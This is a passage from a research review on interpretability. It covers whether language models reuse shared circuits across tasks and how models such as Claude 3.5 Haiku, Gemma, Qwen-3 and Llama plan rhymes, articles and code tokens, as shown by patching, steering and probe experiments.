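The makeup of the component circuits explains much of their low specificity. For a typical prompt in Gemma 2 2B, EAP-IG selected 24 components, of which 20 to 24 were MLP blocks. The model has only 26 MLP blocks, so removing any task's circuit disables most of them, which made a specificity near zero almost inevitable. RelP selected fewer MLP blocks in the two Gemma models, and their specificity rose to 13 or 14 points. But specificity stayed close to zero in the Llama and Qwen models under both methods, so the makeup of the Gemma circuits does not fully explain the low specificity.

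The RelP component circuits were also not very important to their own tasks, so they can't be very specific to them. Removing one lowered accuracy more than removing a random set with the same number of heads and MLP blocks, but the difference was only about 11% of the model's original accuracy. For the other three combinations in the table, it was about 50%.

For each pair of component circuits, the researchers separated the shared components from those unique to one circuit, this time counting only components that were important on every prompt. For most tasks, removing the components unique to a circuit damaged other tasks about as much as the circuit's own task. Addition was an exception, since removing its unique components eliminated 95% of the model's accuracy on addition but only 25% on the other tasks. Coarse units can therefore sometimes reveal specialised machinery.

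The name task was the exception among neuron circuits, since removing its circuit did not reduce accuracy. Li and Subramani found a likely reason when they repeated the experiment on Gemma 2 2B with features from sparse autoencoders. Removing the 256 features that were important on at least half of the name prompts left accuracy at 100%. But removing the features most important to each individual prompt cut the probability of the correct name by a factor of more than 100,000. They conclude that the features common to many prompts represent the sentence template, while the features that select the name vary from prompt to prompt. A circuit built only from components that recur across prompts can therefore leave out the ones that solve the task.

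Apart from this, features gave nearly the same results as neurons. In Gemma 2 2B, their specificity was 28.3% of the model's original accuracy, compared with 29.7% for neurons and −0.2% for components. Feature circuits were much smaller, averaging 226 features against 2,242 neurons. The similar specificity is evidence against the idea that different tasks use the same features and superposition hides this at the level of neurons, since feature circuits should then have been less specific than neuron circuits. However, this evidence comes from one model, and sparse autoencoders can split a general feature into several narrower ones.

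Even these fine-grained circuits were not fully separate. For addition and the three multiple-choice tasks, removing another task's neurons or features still lowered accuracy by 26–31% of its original level. The tasks may share a few important units, or removing hundreds or thousands of units may disrupt the model in general.

### How the choice of unit changes the answer

Suppose an MLP block has 10,000 neurons. Addition uses 100 of them, and answering science questions uses a different 100. If researchers treat the block as a single unit, it belongs to both circuits, and removing it damages both tasks. But the circuits share no neurons there, so researchers could remove either set of 100 without affecting the other task. Component overlap shows that two tasks use the same part of the network, but not that they use it for the same computation, so it tends to exaggerate how much the tasks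 have merged.

Neuron overlap can instead understate how much two tasks share. The neuron circuits that Li and Subramani compared contain only about 4% of the neurons that matter on a typical prompt, because the rest do not recur often enough. Two tasks could share many of those excluded neurons, and the comparison would not show it. The comparison also leaves out attention heads, which were the parts that GPT-2 Medium shared between names and colours. The two sets of results are compatible, because a model could use the same mover heads for many tasks but largely separate MLP neurons for each.

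Larger circuits were also less specific to their tasks. When Li and Subramani started from the top 30% of neurons for each prompt instead of the top 10%, specificity fell from 29.4 to 18.1 points under EAP-IG and from 26.8 to 14.8 under RelP. The neurons that contribute most to a task are more specialised than those that contribute less.

A 2026 study of data-driven circuit discovery found that circuits for variants of a single task overlapped by only 0.30 to 0.66, which gives a baseline for comparing different tasks. The overlap between component circuits for different tasks averages 0.56, within this range, so by this standard the components barely distinguish one task from another. The overlap between neuron circuits for different tasks is well below the range. The comparison is rough because overlap depends on the units and the search method.

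The search method can affect which components appear in a circuit more than the task does. When two methods were applied to the same task, their component circuits had an overlap of 0.23, less than half the average overlap between circuits found by the same method for different tasks.

### Specialised neurons in larger models

Li and Subramani acknowledge that their results could differ in larger models, which may have room for a stable and distinct circuit for each task. Han and colleagues studied six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters. Their 46 tasks cover four domains that depend on different networks in the human brain: language, formal reasoning (including arithmetic, logic and computer code), physical reasoning and social reasoning.

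Each problem has a second version with a small change that reverses the answer. For instance, "The keys on the table" is followed by "are", while "The key on the table" is followed by "is". The researchers looked for neurons whose activity differs between the two versions in a way that affects the model's answer, and kept the top 0.1% for each task.

On average, two tasks shared about 23% of these neurons if they were in the same domain and 6% if they were not. A clustering algorithm given only these overlaps sorted the tasks into nearly the same four domains. Its agreement with the original grouping was 0.78, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Clustering the tasks by prompt similarity gave at most 0.39, so shared wording explains only part of the pattern.

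Han and colleagues then tested whether the top neurons for one task affect other tasks. While the model worked on a different task, they set those neurons to their values on the twin problem. Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9 percentage points when the two tasks were from the same domain, but only 2.5 points when they were from different domains.

| Domain of the altered neurons | Drop on other tasks in that domain | Drop on tasks in other domains |
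|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4 points | 0.5 points |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0 points | 3.0 points |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0 points | 4.1 points |
| Social reasoning | 7.9 points | 2.0 points |

The evidence is weakest for social reasoning, where the difference was not statistically significant. The large drops are also partly due to the method, because values from the twin problem push the model towards a particular wrong answer. When the researchers used average values instead in one model, Qwen2.5-32B, the drop shrank from 32.9 to 8.0 points within formal reasoning and from 2.7 to 0.6 points in other domains, so the neurons still looked specialised.

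Specialisation by domain also involves partial merging, because tasks in the same domain have what we earlier called shared parts. Arithmetic, logic and code have different rules and notations, but they share many more of their top neurons with one another than with tasks about people or physical objects. These shared neurons might encode operations useful throughout formal reasoning, or simpler properties that the tasks have in common, such as the kind of answer they require.

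If separate machinery merged as models grew, the overlap between domains should rise with size, and the ratio of within-domain to between-domain overlap should fall. The six models show no such trend:

| Model | Parameters | Overlap within domains | Overlap between domains | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Small | 24 billion | 11.1% | 3.2% | 3.5 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 32 billion | 12.4% | 2.6% | 4.8 |
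| OLMo-2-32B | 32 billion | 13.9% | 2.3% | 5.9 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 70 billion | 11.7% | 3.3% | 3.5 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 72 billion | 14.2% | 3.5% | 4.1 |
| Mistral-Large | 123 billion | 12.5% | 2.9% | 4.3 |

The larger Qwen model has more overlap between domains and a lower ratio than the smaller one, as expected if circuits merge with size. The two Mistral models show the opposite pattern. A weak trend could easily go unnoticed in six models from four families, but the results rule out a rapid loss of specialisation over this range of sizes.

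Han and colleagues also applied their method to GPT-2 Small, which has only 124 million parameters. It did well on the language tasks but failed nearly all the reasoning tasks. Its neurons for language were distinct from those for everything else, but its neurons for the three kinds of reasoning were not clearly distinct from one another. Specialisation therefore seems to accompany the ability to do a task. But a model that can't solve a problem has no working circuit to compare, so this result does not show that reasoning began with shared machinery and later split up.

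To see how sharing develops, researchers would need to compare tasks at several points in one model's training. Han and colleagues examined only finished models. Li and Subramani followed one model, OLMo-2-1B, through training, but they compared the components used by different prompts for the same task. The overlap was highest during the first 32 billion tokens, when 44–67% of a typical prompt's circuit was common to at least 95% of the task's prompts. It then declined for most of the four-trillion-token run. This suggests that training can make even a single task's circuit less uniform across prompts. However, the model's accuracy on several of the tasks stayed near chance until late in training, so the early circuits may have contributed little to solving those tasks.

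As in the smaller models, the contrast between domains depended on how many neurons the researchers counted. Among the top 0.05% of neurons, overlap within domains was 5.4 times the overlap between domains. Among the top 5%, it was only 1.4 times as high (14.1% against 10.2%). Random sets of that size would overlap by about 2.6%, so most of the overlap between domains is not chance. In Qwen2.5-32B, altering the top 5% for one task also reduced accuracy in other domains by about 17 points, compared with 43 points in its own. The models seem to have highly specialised neurons for each domain alongside a larger number that contribute a little to many domains.

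Han and colleagues propose that specialisation protects against interference. Predicting the end of a detective novel, for example, can require deductive logic, an understanding of people's motives and a sense of where a bullet could have travelled. If these computations used the same neurons at the same time, they could corrupt one another. Training on one could also damage the others, as in the earlier argument about opposing gradients. The pressure to specialise would remain as a model grew, and a larger model would have more room to keep its computations apart, so growth might preserve specialisation. Their experiments don't test this explanation directly.

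Han and colleagues cite work by Michael Hanna, Yonatan Belinkov and Sandro Pezzelle, who found that circuits for grammar and word meaning were partly separate from circuits for reasoning and factual knowledge. Ablation experiments like those of Han and colleagues show which units a task needs, but not whether another task's circuit could do the same job. The functional test in *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?* addresses that question.

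### The same steps in different units

Grammar and physics have little in common, so large differences between such domains might be expected. *Weight Patching* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examined six tasks that are much more alike, all of them instructions about the form of a response, such as writing in capitals, avoiding commas or including a title.

The researchers compared base models, which have learned only to predict text, with versions trained further to follow instructions. To find where this training had stored an ability, they copied the weights of one attention head or neuron from the trained version into the base model. They then measured how much this restored the trained model's internal response to the instruction.

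That response is a direction in the residual stream. The researchers found it by averaging the difference between activations with the instruction and without it, at a layer in the middle or later part of the network. If S measures how closely a model's activations point in this direction, the score for a head or neuron is

(S_patched − S_base) / (S_trained − S_base)

If S is 0.2 in the base model, 0.7 in the trained one and 0.3 after the transplant, the score is 0.1/0.5, so the transplant restored a fifth of the difference. Testing every neuron exactly would have taken the researchers about 20 days for their largest model, so they used a faster approximation to select candidates.

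The same three stages appeared for all six instructions. Neurons in early layers signal that an instruction is present. Attention heads in the middle layers collect this signal and pass it on, and later neurons turn it into the required output. When Sun and colleagues disabled a few of the important middle heads, the model stopped following the instruction. But restoring only those heads in the base model had little effect, as expected if they pass on a signal that originates elsewhere.

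Evidence for this organisation came from Llama models with 3, 8 and 13 billion parameters. In each model, the researchers traced back from the most important heads to the neurons supplying them. For the best-matching head, weight patching had independently identified an average of 54–57% of these neurons. The overlap showed no consistent trend with model size.

The units differed across instructions much more than the stages did, with limited overlap among the most important heads and neurons. When Sun and colleagues restored the 2,000 early neurons they had found for one instruction, the base model usually improved most on that instruction, with smaller gains on some of the others. This pattern is close to a shared template with some shared parts. The researchers report the three stages at all three model sizes, but they compare units across instructions mainly in the 3-billion-parameter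 model, so the comparison doesn't show whether the overlap changes with size.

Weight patching may also miss shared machinery because it detects only what changed when a base model learned to follow instructions. If the base model already had a general mechanism for reading instructions, and further training didn't change it, copying its weights would have no effect and the mechanism would score zero. The method could then find six separate sets of neurons without detecting the one mechanism they all connect to. The results are also limited by the choice of instructions, because the researchers used only the six for which they could find a reliable direction.

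### General machinery or common infrastructure

Components shared by many tasks could be general machinery that performs a recognisable operation on whatever the task supplies. They could instead be infrastructure that almost any text requires, such as the blocks that turn tokens into a usable form. Li and Subramani examined what the shared components do in Llama-3.2-3B. Of the 17 components that belonged to the circuits for all six of their tasks, 14 were MLP blocks and three were attention heads.

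The three heads behave quite differently:

- One in layer 4 directs 76% of its attention to a marker that opens every text. Researchers often interpret this habit as a sign that a head has little to do.
- One in layer 15 attends to whatever the task is about. At the end of the prompt, it directs 34% of its attention to the digits in addition, 47% to the names in the name task and 47% to the truth values in Boolean logic.
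- One in layer 9 divides its attention between the opening marker and the rest of the prompt. In multiple-choice questions, it attends to the answer labels more than about 90% of the model's heads do.

The head in layer 15 looks like general machinery because it seems to pick out the relevant items in very different prompts, while the head in layer 4 looks more like infrastructure. But these descriptions are based on where the heads attend, and the researchers did not test what information they pass on.

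They also left the 14 MLP blocks for future work, but suggest that such blocks may store knowledge, convert tokens into useful representations or adjust information about position. The neuron and feature results also raise the possibility that tasks share many of these blocks but use separate neurons within them. Overlap in MLP blocks is therefore poor evidence of general machinery.

The case for general machinery is stronger with the mover heads in GPT-2 Medium. They have an identifiable function, copying an item from the prompt, and they responded to the same kind of signal for names and colours. Some of them also copy the names of capital cities. Li and Subramani point out that such reuse could help models generalise by letting them apply familiar operations to new material.

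A mover head may be both general machinery and infrastructure, because copying is useful in so many tasks. It also does the same thing whatever the goal is, so two planners could both use it and still be separate.

Removing a shared planner should damage every task that involves planning, so low specificity would not be evidence against one. But removing something that all text requires would also have low specificity. To distinguish the two, an experiment would need to include tasks that require no planning and show that they survive. It would also need to remove neurons or features that are fine-grained enough to leave unrelated computations intact.

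## Planning in rhyme and code across language models

Researchers have to find planning circuits before they can compare them, and few of the tasks in the last section call for planning. Rhyming poetry is a better test because a line has to make sense and end on the right sound. A model could improvise, choosing a rhyme only when it reaches the last word, or it could plan, choosing the last word first and writing a line that leads up to it. Lindsey and colleagues found evidence that Claude 3.5 Haiku often plans, although they had expected it to improvise.

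### How Claude reaches "rabbit"

They gave the model the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," and it added "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Working backwards from "rabbit", they traced these steps:

1. Features at the word "it" activate features for words that rhyme with it.
2. At the line break, before the second line begins, these activate features for possible last words, including "rabbit" and "habit".
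3. As the model writes the line, the "rabbit" features promote words that lead up to a rabbit. For example, they activate features for comparisons, which make "like" more likely.
4. Just before the end of the line, the "rabbit" features activate others that raise the logit of "rabbit".

The link from the line break to the last word is forward planning, and the effect on "like" is backward planning.

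To test this account, the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features at the line break. The model ended the line with "habit" instead and also changed the words before it, writing "His hunger was a powerful habit". The new line didn't need a comparison because hunger can be a habit. In another test, the researchers suppressed both the "rabbit" and "habit" features and activated a "green" feature from a different poem, at one token position at a time. This intervention affected the last word only at the line break.

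They then injected "rabbit" or "green" into a random sample of 25 poems, and the model ended its line with the injected word in 70% of cases. The model had originally followed "The silver moon casts its gentle light" with a line ending in "night". With "green" injected, it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green." The new line doesn't rhyme, but it leads naturally to its last word.

Within poetry, this machinery can therefore be redirected, even towards a word that doesn't fit the rhyme. The goal is also in the kind of common format that a shared planner would need, because the "green" feature is active on the word "green" in many contexts, including when it is misspelled. But all these tests used poems, so they don't show whether the same machinery also works towards goals in code or prose.

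Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. The transcoder may have missed some of these features, or the model may not always plan ahead. The model and transcoder are proprietary, so outside researchers can't repeat the experiment and have looked for similar planning in open models instead.

### Decodable words and plans

Many researchers have looked for plans with probes, and some, including Nicholas Pochinkov and colleagues in *ParaScopes* (2025), treat a successful probe as enough evidence of planning. They define a model as planning a paragraph if its activations contain decodable information about the paragraph before the model writes it. In small models, they decoded information equivalent to at least five tokens of future text. They chose this definition to avoid asking whether models plan in a human sense, and they hope such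 decoders will help people monitor models.

*Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning* (2026) uses a similar measure, the share of variation in future tokens that current activations can predict, and interprets it as the strength of planning. In a task where models generate random samples, this share rose to nearly 0.8 for a Llama model and approached 1 for a Qwen model as the context grew.

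Dong and colleagues probed models' representations of a story prompt for information about the story to come and took success as evidence of planning. Hanna and Ameisen object that this and similar studies find evidence of a goal without showing any reasoning towards it. They also cite earlier research by Ravichander and colleagues, in which probes read out information that a model didn't need for its task. Their example of a model that counts in twos also applies, since regular output is easy to predict without any plan.

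A probe can also work out an answer that the model never represented. In *Before the Choice*, Sion (2026) used a probe to look in a model's activations for a path that was available in a simple symbolic world but that the model had not chosen. In one version of the test, identifying the chosen path could be enough to infer the unchosen one by elimination. In another, the probe got 2.0% of paired cases right, while a baseline that used only the text and the model's choice got 19.5%. Sion doesn't take this failure as evidence that the model lacked the information.

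Part of the dispute is about what "plan" should mean. But decoding a goal from a model's activations is not enough to show that its planning circuits have merged. Probes could find future words in poems, stories and code even if the model used separate circuits for each, or did not use the information the probes found.

### Where models keep the rhyme

Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, applied probes and activation patching to the same task, which shows how much the two methods' results can differ. They studied couplets in Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 models with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters.

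A control experiment measured how well probes could predict later tokens in ordinary text. Accuracy fell steadily with distance, and at eight tokens ahead the probes did no better than a guess based on how common each token was. The models then completed 1,200 couplets, of which 1,000 were used to train probes and 200 to test them. The rhyming word came an average of about eight tokens after the line break, yet probes at the line break predicted it far better than the control probes predicted tokens at that distance. The line-break probes also did better than probes at the first few words of the second line, which were closer to the rhyme.

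This signal grew with model size. Ma and Rui measured how much more accurate a probe was at the line break than at the next token, at the layer where the difference was largest. In Gemma-3, this difference rose from 0.11 in the 1-billion-parameter model to 0.38 in the 27-billion-parameter model. In Qwen3 and Llama-3, models with up to 8 billion parameters showed no clear difference, but the largest model in each family did. This evidence suggests but does not establish that all three families learn to plan at the line break as they grow.

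The patching experiment tested whether the models use this information. One pair of prompts contained the lines "She felt a sudden sense of fright" and "She felt a sudden sense of fear", each followed by "and hoped that". Ma and Rui ran the "fright" prompt but replaced the activation at the line break with the one from the "fear" prompt. If the model relies on that activation, its completion should now tend to rhyme with "fear", as in "and hoped that someone would appear". They also tried patching the activation at the rhyme word, and ran both tests at each layer with five pairs of prompts and 20 completions per pair.

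In the early layers of Gemma-3-27B, patching the rhyme word usually changed the rhyme. Around layer 30 of 62, this effect dropped sharply, and patching the line break began to change the rhyme instead. The effect of patching the line break peaked at layer 33, where the share of completions with the new rhyme was 0.63 (95% interval 0.48 to 0.78). Ma and Rui call this change a handoff. The model copies information about the rhyme from the word to the line break, and later positions use that copy, so patching the rhyme word after this point has little effect.

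Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B showed no handoff. Patching the rhyme word worked throughout their layers, but patching the line break had almost no effect in any layer. The contrast was just as clear when Ma and Rui patched all layers at once:

| Model | New rhyme after patching the rhyme word | New rhyme after patching the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |
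| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |

None of the other ten models exceeded 7% at the line break. Replacing the activation at the rhyme word with zeros, or with one from an unrelated sentence, produced almost no new rhymes, so the effect of patching there did not come only from disturbing the model. Ma and Rui also steered the models by adding a direction associated with a different rhyme, and the results for the three largest models agreed with those from patching. In Gemma-3-27B, steering at the line break between layers 30 and 40 produced the new rhyme in about 85–95% of completions.

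Ma and Rui found that five attention heads, two in layer 30 and three in layer 28, carry rhyme information from the rhyme word to the line break. Patching any single head had no measurable effect, so they ranked the heads by how strongly they attended from the line break to the rhyme word and patched the top few together. Patching up to three heads did almost nothing, but patching five produced the new rhyme in 46% of completions. A stricter test that isolated the route from the rhyme word through these heads to the line break reached 57%, about 90% of the effect of replacing the whole activation at the best layer. Patching random sets of heads or the MLP blocks at the line break had no effect.

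The result is weaker evidence of planning than Claude's "rabbit". Ma and Rui measured only the final rhyme, so they didn't test whether the patch also changed the words leading up to it. The line break might store only the required sound, with the model choosing the word at the end. The experiment also used only five pairs of prompts, and the effect of patching at the best layer ranged from 40% to 90%.

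The null results for Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B show only that these models don't use the line break to store the rhyme. They could still plan from information held at the rhyme word. To test this, researchers need to look at how the rest of the line changes.

### Steering 23 models

In *What's the plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) steered the rhymes of 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They used ten rhyme families, such as words that rhyme with "light". To steer a model from one family to another, they averaged its activations at the end of many lines from each family, took the difference between the two averages, and added 1.5 times that difference at a single token in a new prompt. After a line ending in "a bird's wing", Gemma2 9B would normally write "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When steered towards "light", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden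 light".

Steering at the last word of the first line worked in all the models, and in most of them it produced the new rhyme about as often as the model normally rhymed. By itself, this is weak evidence of planning. If steering makes the model treat "wing" as "light", even a model that chooses its rhyme only at the end of the next line will end on a different sound.

To test for backward planning, Maar and colleagues deleted the first line and the last word of the second, then asked the model to fill in the missing word. If the second line was planned to end in "light", the rest of it should still suggest a word with that sound, even without the first line. In every model, the new word belonged to the original rhyme family more often than chance. After steering towards a new rhyme family, the new word belonged to that family at similar rates. A model that improvised, continuing the line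 until a rhyming word happened to fit, might also beat chance, but this would not explain why steering also changed the models' predictions for words earlier in the line.

The researchers conclude that planning is universal among the models they tested, although weaker in smaller ones. Its location is less consistent. Steering at the line break had a pronounced effect only in Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B. Even Gemma3 27B did not rely on the line break alone. It could still rhyme and plan well when the researchers blocked attention to either the line break or the rhyme word, but not when they blocked attention to both.

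The Gemma models may plan a rhyme sound more readily than a specific word. When Maar and colleagues tried to make them end a line with "night" instead of its rhyme "light", or the reverse, the word's probability changed by at most 20% in Gemma2 9B and 50% in Gemma3 27B. Claude ended lines with an injected word more often, though the experiments used different methods.

Maar and colleagues also studied questions whose answers require "a" or "an", such as "a heart" and "an eye". In all 23 models, steering at the end of the question changed both the noun and the article, which the model writes before the noun. With evidence of planning in two tasks, the researchers could ask whether the tasks use the same machinery.

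In Gemma2 9B, two attention heads carried much of the rhyme information forward. They attended to the last word of the first line and to the line break. Copying only these heads' steered activations into an unsteered run reproduced 59–93% of the effect of steering in four couplets. MLP blocks in layers 30 to 39 then turned this information into predictions of particular words. In question answering, the two heads contributed little, and a head in layer 39 seemed particularly important. The final MLP blocks mattered in both tasks.

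Maar and colleagues describe the two circuits as similar in shape but different in detail, which is closest to what this report calls a shared template. The final MLP blocks could also contain shared parts, but the researchers did not count shared neurons. They also did not test whether disabling the rhyme circuit leaves the choice of article intact, so the evidence for separate circuits is only suggestive.

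### One small model that plans and improvises

In Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, the researchers looked for differences between tasks within a single small model, Gemma-2-2B. They count a feature as part of a plan if it meets two criteria:

- **Future-token encoding:** the feature's output direction promotes a particular token that the model will write later.
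- **Precursor influence:** suppressing the feature at an earlier position changes the next token, changes at least one token between that and the planned one, and removes the planned token from the text.

If a feature promotes a later token but affects it only just before the model writes it, they count this as improvisation.

Testing every feature at every position would require tens of millions of tests for a prompt of 100 tokens, so they used a pipeline to narrow the search:

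1. Find a small set of features that can largely reproduce the model's prediction of the next token when all the others are switched off.
2. Keep those that promote a token appearing later in the model's answer, and group them by that token and by their place in the network.
3. Suppress each group, let the model write the rest of the answer again, and check for precursor influence.
4. For groups that pass, search backwards for the earliest position at which the plan has an effect.
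5. Test the remaining features just before the later token to see whether the model improvised it.

The pipeline leaves some cases undecided. If the later token already appears in the prompt, a feature for it may only reflect the token's presence there. If suppressing that feature turns the answer into nonsense, the suppression may have damaged the model rather than removed a plan.

Nainani and colleagues first tried the carrot couplet on the instruction-tuned version of the model. It wrote "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit", which rhymes, but the pipeline found no planning in the line. The circuit for "habit" included features for sounds such as "et" and features for compulsion, as in "had to grab". Features that promote "habit" mattered only at the last word. The model therefore seems to have improvised its rhyme, whereas Claude planned one in advance.

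They then ran the pipeline on 60 short programming problems that the model could solve. It classified 13 as planning and 11 as improvisation, and gave the other 36 neither label. In one planning case, the model had to sort a list by the second value in each entry, which Python numbers as 1 because it counts from zero. A feature promoting "1" was already active just before the model wrote the comma that introduces the sorting rule. When the researchers suppressed the feature, the model closed the bracket instead of writing the comma, and the program failed its tests.

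In another problem, the model had to find the nth tetrahedral number, which is n(n + 1)(n + 2)/6. A feature promoted the "2" in (n + 2) before the model wrote the opening bracket of this formula. Suppressing this feature made the model switch to a different, incorrect method.

These criteria don't fully distinguish a plan from a feature that matters only for the next token. Once the model closes the bracket instead of writing a comma, the rest of the line changes and the "1" will probably disappear, even if the feature had no further effect. The case for a plan therefore depends heavily on whether the feature represents the later "1". Nainani and colleagues acknowledge that some of the features they found also promote unrelated tokens.

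Instruction tuning affected how well the model planned. The base version, which had not been trained to follow instructions, solved all 11 improvised problems but only 7 of the 13 planned ones. On the tetrahedral problem, some of its features promoted the correct "2" and others promoted a minus sign from a wrong formula. Suppressing the minus-sign features produced the correct answer. Instruction tuning therefore seems to have improved the choice between existing plans rather than created the ability to plan.

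Jacopin (2026), in *Planning or Improvisation?*, looked harder for a plan at the line break in four open models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters, including the base version of Gemma 2 2B. Injecting "around" there in Gemma made it the first word of the new line in 703 of 720 samples but did not change the rhyme, so the intervention had affected the next word rather than a plan for the line's last word. A typical result, "Around the beach he soon found out", still ended on the original sound.

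The injected features might have been the wrong ones, so Jacopin also replaced Gemma's entire residual stream at the line break with the stream from a poem identical except for its latest rhyme word. The new rhyme appeared in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the replacement, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The two streams did differ, so the line break contained information about the preceding word, but this information had no detectable effect on the rhyme. Like Ma and Rui's null results, this is evidence against a plan at the line break but not against one at the rhyme word.

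The different definitions help explain why Maar and colleagues find planning in every model while Nainani and colleagues find improvisation. A model that prepares for a sound at the rhyme word without settling on a particular word could count as planning in the first study and improvising in the second.

### Size, model family and task

Steering at the line break works in Gemma2 9B, but Ma and Rui found no comparable effect in Qwen3-32B or Llama-3.1-70B, which are several times larger. If scale alone led to one planner, models of similar size should plan in similar ways, and a model large enough to plan one task should be able to plan others. The open models don't fit this pattern, so something other than size, such as the architecture or the training data, must explain the difference. Ma and Rui leave open which it is.

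Size may still matter within a family. Gemma-3 relies on the line break at 27 billion parameters but not at 12 billion, although a probe can detect the rhyme there even in the 1-billion-parameter model. But this is a single change in one family, and it concerns where the model stores a rhyme. Moving information to the line break might make planning easier, but it doesn't make a rhyme circuit usable for other goals. Hanna and Ameisen, who used transcoders to study couplets in Qwen-3, also found that the ability to rhyme can develop before long-range planning.

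Variation between tasks bears more directly on merging. Gemma-2-2B seems to plan when writing some short Python programs and improvise when writing others. It could have narrow planning circuits for a few common patterns, such as sorting by a chosen value, or a more general planner that it uses only when a shortcut fails, as some of the theoretical arguments predict. Nainani and colleagues did not compare the circuits behind their 13 planning cases, so their results are compatible with either explanation.

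These results count against the idea that a single planner appears automatically once a model reaches a certain size, at least up to 70 billion parameters. They don't rule one out in larger models or in models trained on more varied tasks. Some experiments compared base and instruction-tuned versions of the same model, but none systematically varied the range of training tasks while keeping model size fixed. Claude 3.5 Haiku can write towards many different words in poetry, but the only direct comparison between two planning tasks, in Gemma2 9B, suggests that the model uses similar procedures that depend on different attention heads.

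## How planning changes with size in the Qwen-3 models

Comparing models from different families mixes the effect of size with the effects of architecture and training data. Hanna and Ameisen reduced this problem by studying only the Qwen-3 family. They traced circuits in models with 0.6, 1.7, 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters, and tested only the outputs of the 32-billion-parameter model because they had no transcoders for it. Their tasks range from choosing an article to fit the next word to writing a whole line that leads to a rhyme. The study is therefore the most direct evidence so far on whether planning in different tasks comes to depend on one mechanism as models grow.

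### From "accountant" to "an"

The article task has 458 descriptions of professions and objects, of which 353 call for "a" and 105 for "an". Each prompt starts with a solved example, such as "Someone who studies living organisms is a biologist", because the models otherwise don't recognise the format. A model that always wrote "a" would be right 77% of the time, so Hanna and Ameisen scored the two articles separately.

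When the right answer was "a", every model chose it more than 80% of the time. When it was "an", the two smallest models always got it wrong. Accuracy on "an" then rose smoothly with size through the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models and passed 80% at 14 billion.

In the 14-billion-parameter model, the circuit for "Someone who handles financial records is" works like this:

1. At the word "is", features for accountants become active.
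2. These activate features that promote the word "accountant" or its first letters.
3. Those in turn activate features that promote "an", which raise its logit above that of "a".

The accountant features seem to represent the word in any context, like Claude's "green" feature, and have no special connection to planning.

To test the circuit in every model, the researchers selected planning features automatically. They took the features active at "is" that either promote the expected noun or have it in at least five of the ten texts that activate them most strongly. They set these features to zero when the model had chosen the right article and multiplied them by five when it had chosen the wrong one.

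Zeroing the features made "an" less likely, and amplifying them made it much more likely, including in the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models. Amplifying the same number of randomly chosen features didn't make "an" more likely. Zeroing or amplifying the original features had little effect on sentences that called for "a", so the models seem to treat "a" as the default and use the planned noun mainly to override it. This fits the suggestion that networks handle common cases with shortcuts and plan only for the rest.

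The accountant features might also have raised the logit of "an" directly, without the later steps, because each feature adds a vector to the residual stream and that vector may point partly towards "an". To check this, the researchers changed the planning features again but froze all the model's other features. The effects were much weaker, and amplification now hurt as often as it helped. Much of the influence therefore passes through the later features that promote an article.

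### Partly formed circuits in the mid-sized models

Hanna and Ameisen call the circuits in the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models "nascent". To find out what these circuits lack, they counted the planning features active on sentences that call for "an". The two smallest models had few, whether or not they chose correctly. The 14-billion-parameter model had many either way. The 4- and 8-billion-parameter models had many when they chose correctly and far fewer when they didn't.

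Amplifying the planning features corrects many of the mid-sized models' mistakes, so the later part of the circuit must already work to some extent. The weak point is the first step, where the description activates the noun. Between 4 and 14 billion parameters, the same kind of circuit seems to become more reliable, with no sign that a more general mechanism replaces it. But these models were trained separately, so comparing them can't show how a circuit develops within one network.

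### Verbs, Spanish nouns and Chinese measure words

The researchers tested two similar choices, between "is" and "are" in "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there is 1" and between the Spanish articles "el" and "la". The table shows how often the models chose the less common form when it was correct.

| Choice | Prompts | Less common form | Accuracy on that form |
|---|---|---|---|
| a / an | 458 | an | 0% at 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters, above 80% at 14 billion |
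| is / are | 360 | is | just below chance at 4 billion, 100% from 8 billion |
| el / la | 411 | la | never above 60% |

Small models can do the subtraction but get the verb wrong, writing sentences like "there are 1 dog". When given the wrong verb, the smaller models still produced the right number nearly every time, while the 14- and 32-billion-parameter models often changed the number to agree with the verb. The smaller models lack the link between the answer and the verb before it.

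Maar and colleagues ran a small version of the verb test on Gemma3 27B. They asked how many keys are left if there were 7 and 4 were lost, and steered the model at the question mark towards the answer 1. It then wrote "is" in 93% of samples and "1" in 58%. When they wrote "is" into the prompt instead of steering, the model never answered "1", so steering must have changed the planned number as well as the verb. This was one of their best cases, and on most prompts the number rarely changed.

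In Spanish, the Qwen-3 models had few planning features, and these often responded to the English word for the object. Changing the features had little effect. Hanna and Ameisen suspect that the models aren't good enough at Spanish.

The researchers had more success in Chinese, where a noun that follows a number needs a particular measure word, like "head" in "four head of cattle". They wrote ten sentences that each call for a different measure word, then suppressed the planning features of one sentence and activated those of another. In the smallest model, this produced the other sentence's measure word about 20% of the time, and the rate generally rose with model size, to 52%.

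The Chinese circuits often had features for measure words in general but no identifiable features for a specific measure word. The swap kept about half its effect when the later features were frozen, perhaps because some measure words are close in meaning to their nouns. A planned noun can therefore influence the preceding word by different routes in different tasks.

### A circuit that looks back for the rhyme

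All these tasks require looking only one word ahead. A test of longer plans used 985 first lines of couplets, which Qwen-3 32B wrote on 43 topics, including war and weather. Each model had to supply the second line. The 14-billion-parameter model rhymed about 60% of the time, or 80% counting near-rhymes that share a vowel, such as "craze" and "page". Smaller models did worse.

In one couplet, the first line was "Fury burns where calm once stayed", and the 14-billion-parameter model answered "Hope flickers where the shadows laid". Its circuit, which is typical of the larger models, has these steps:

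1. The model begins the second line with little sign of planning.
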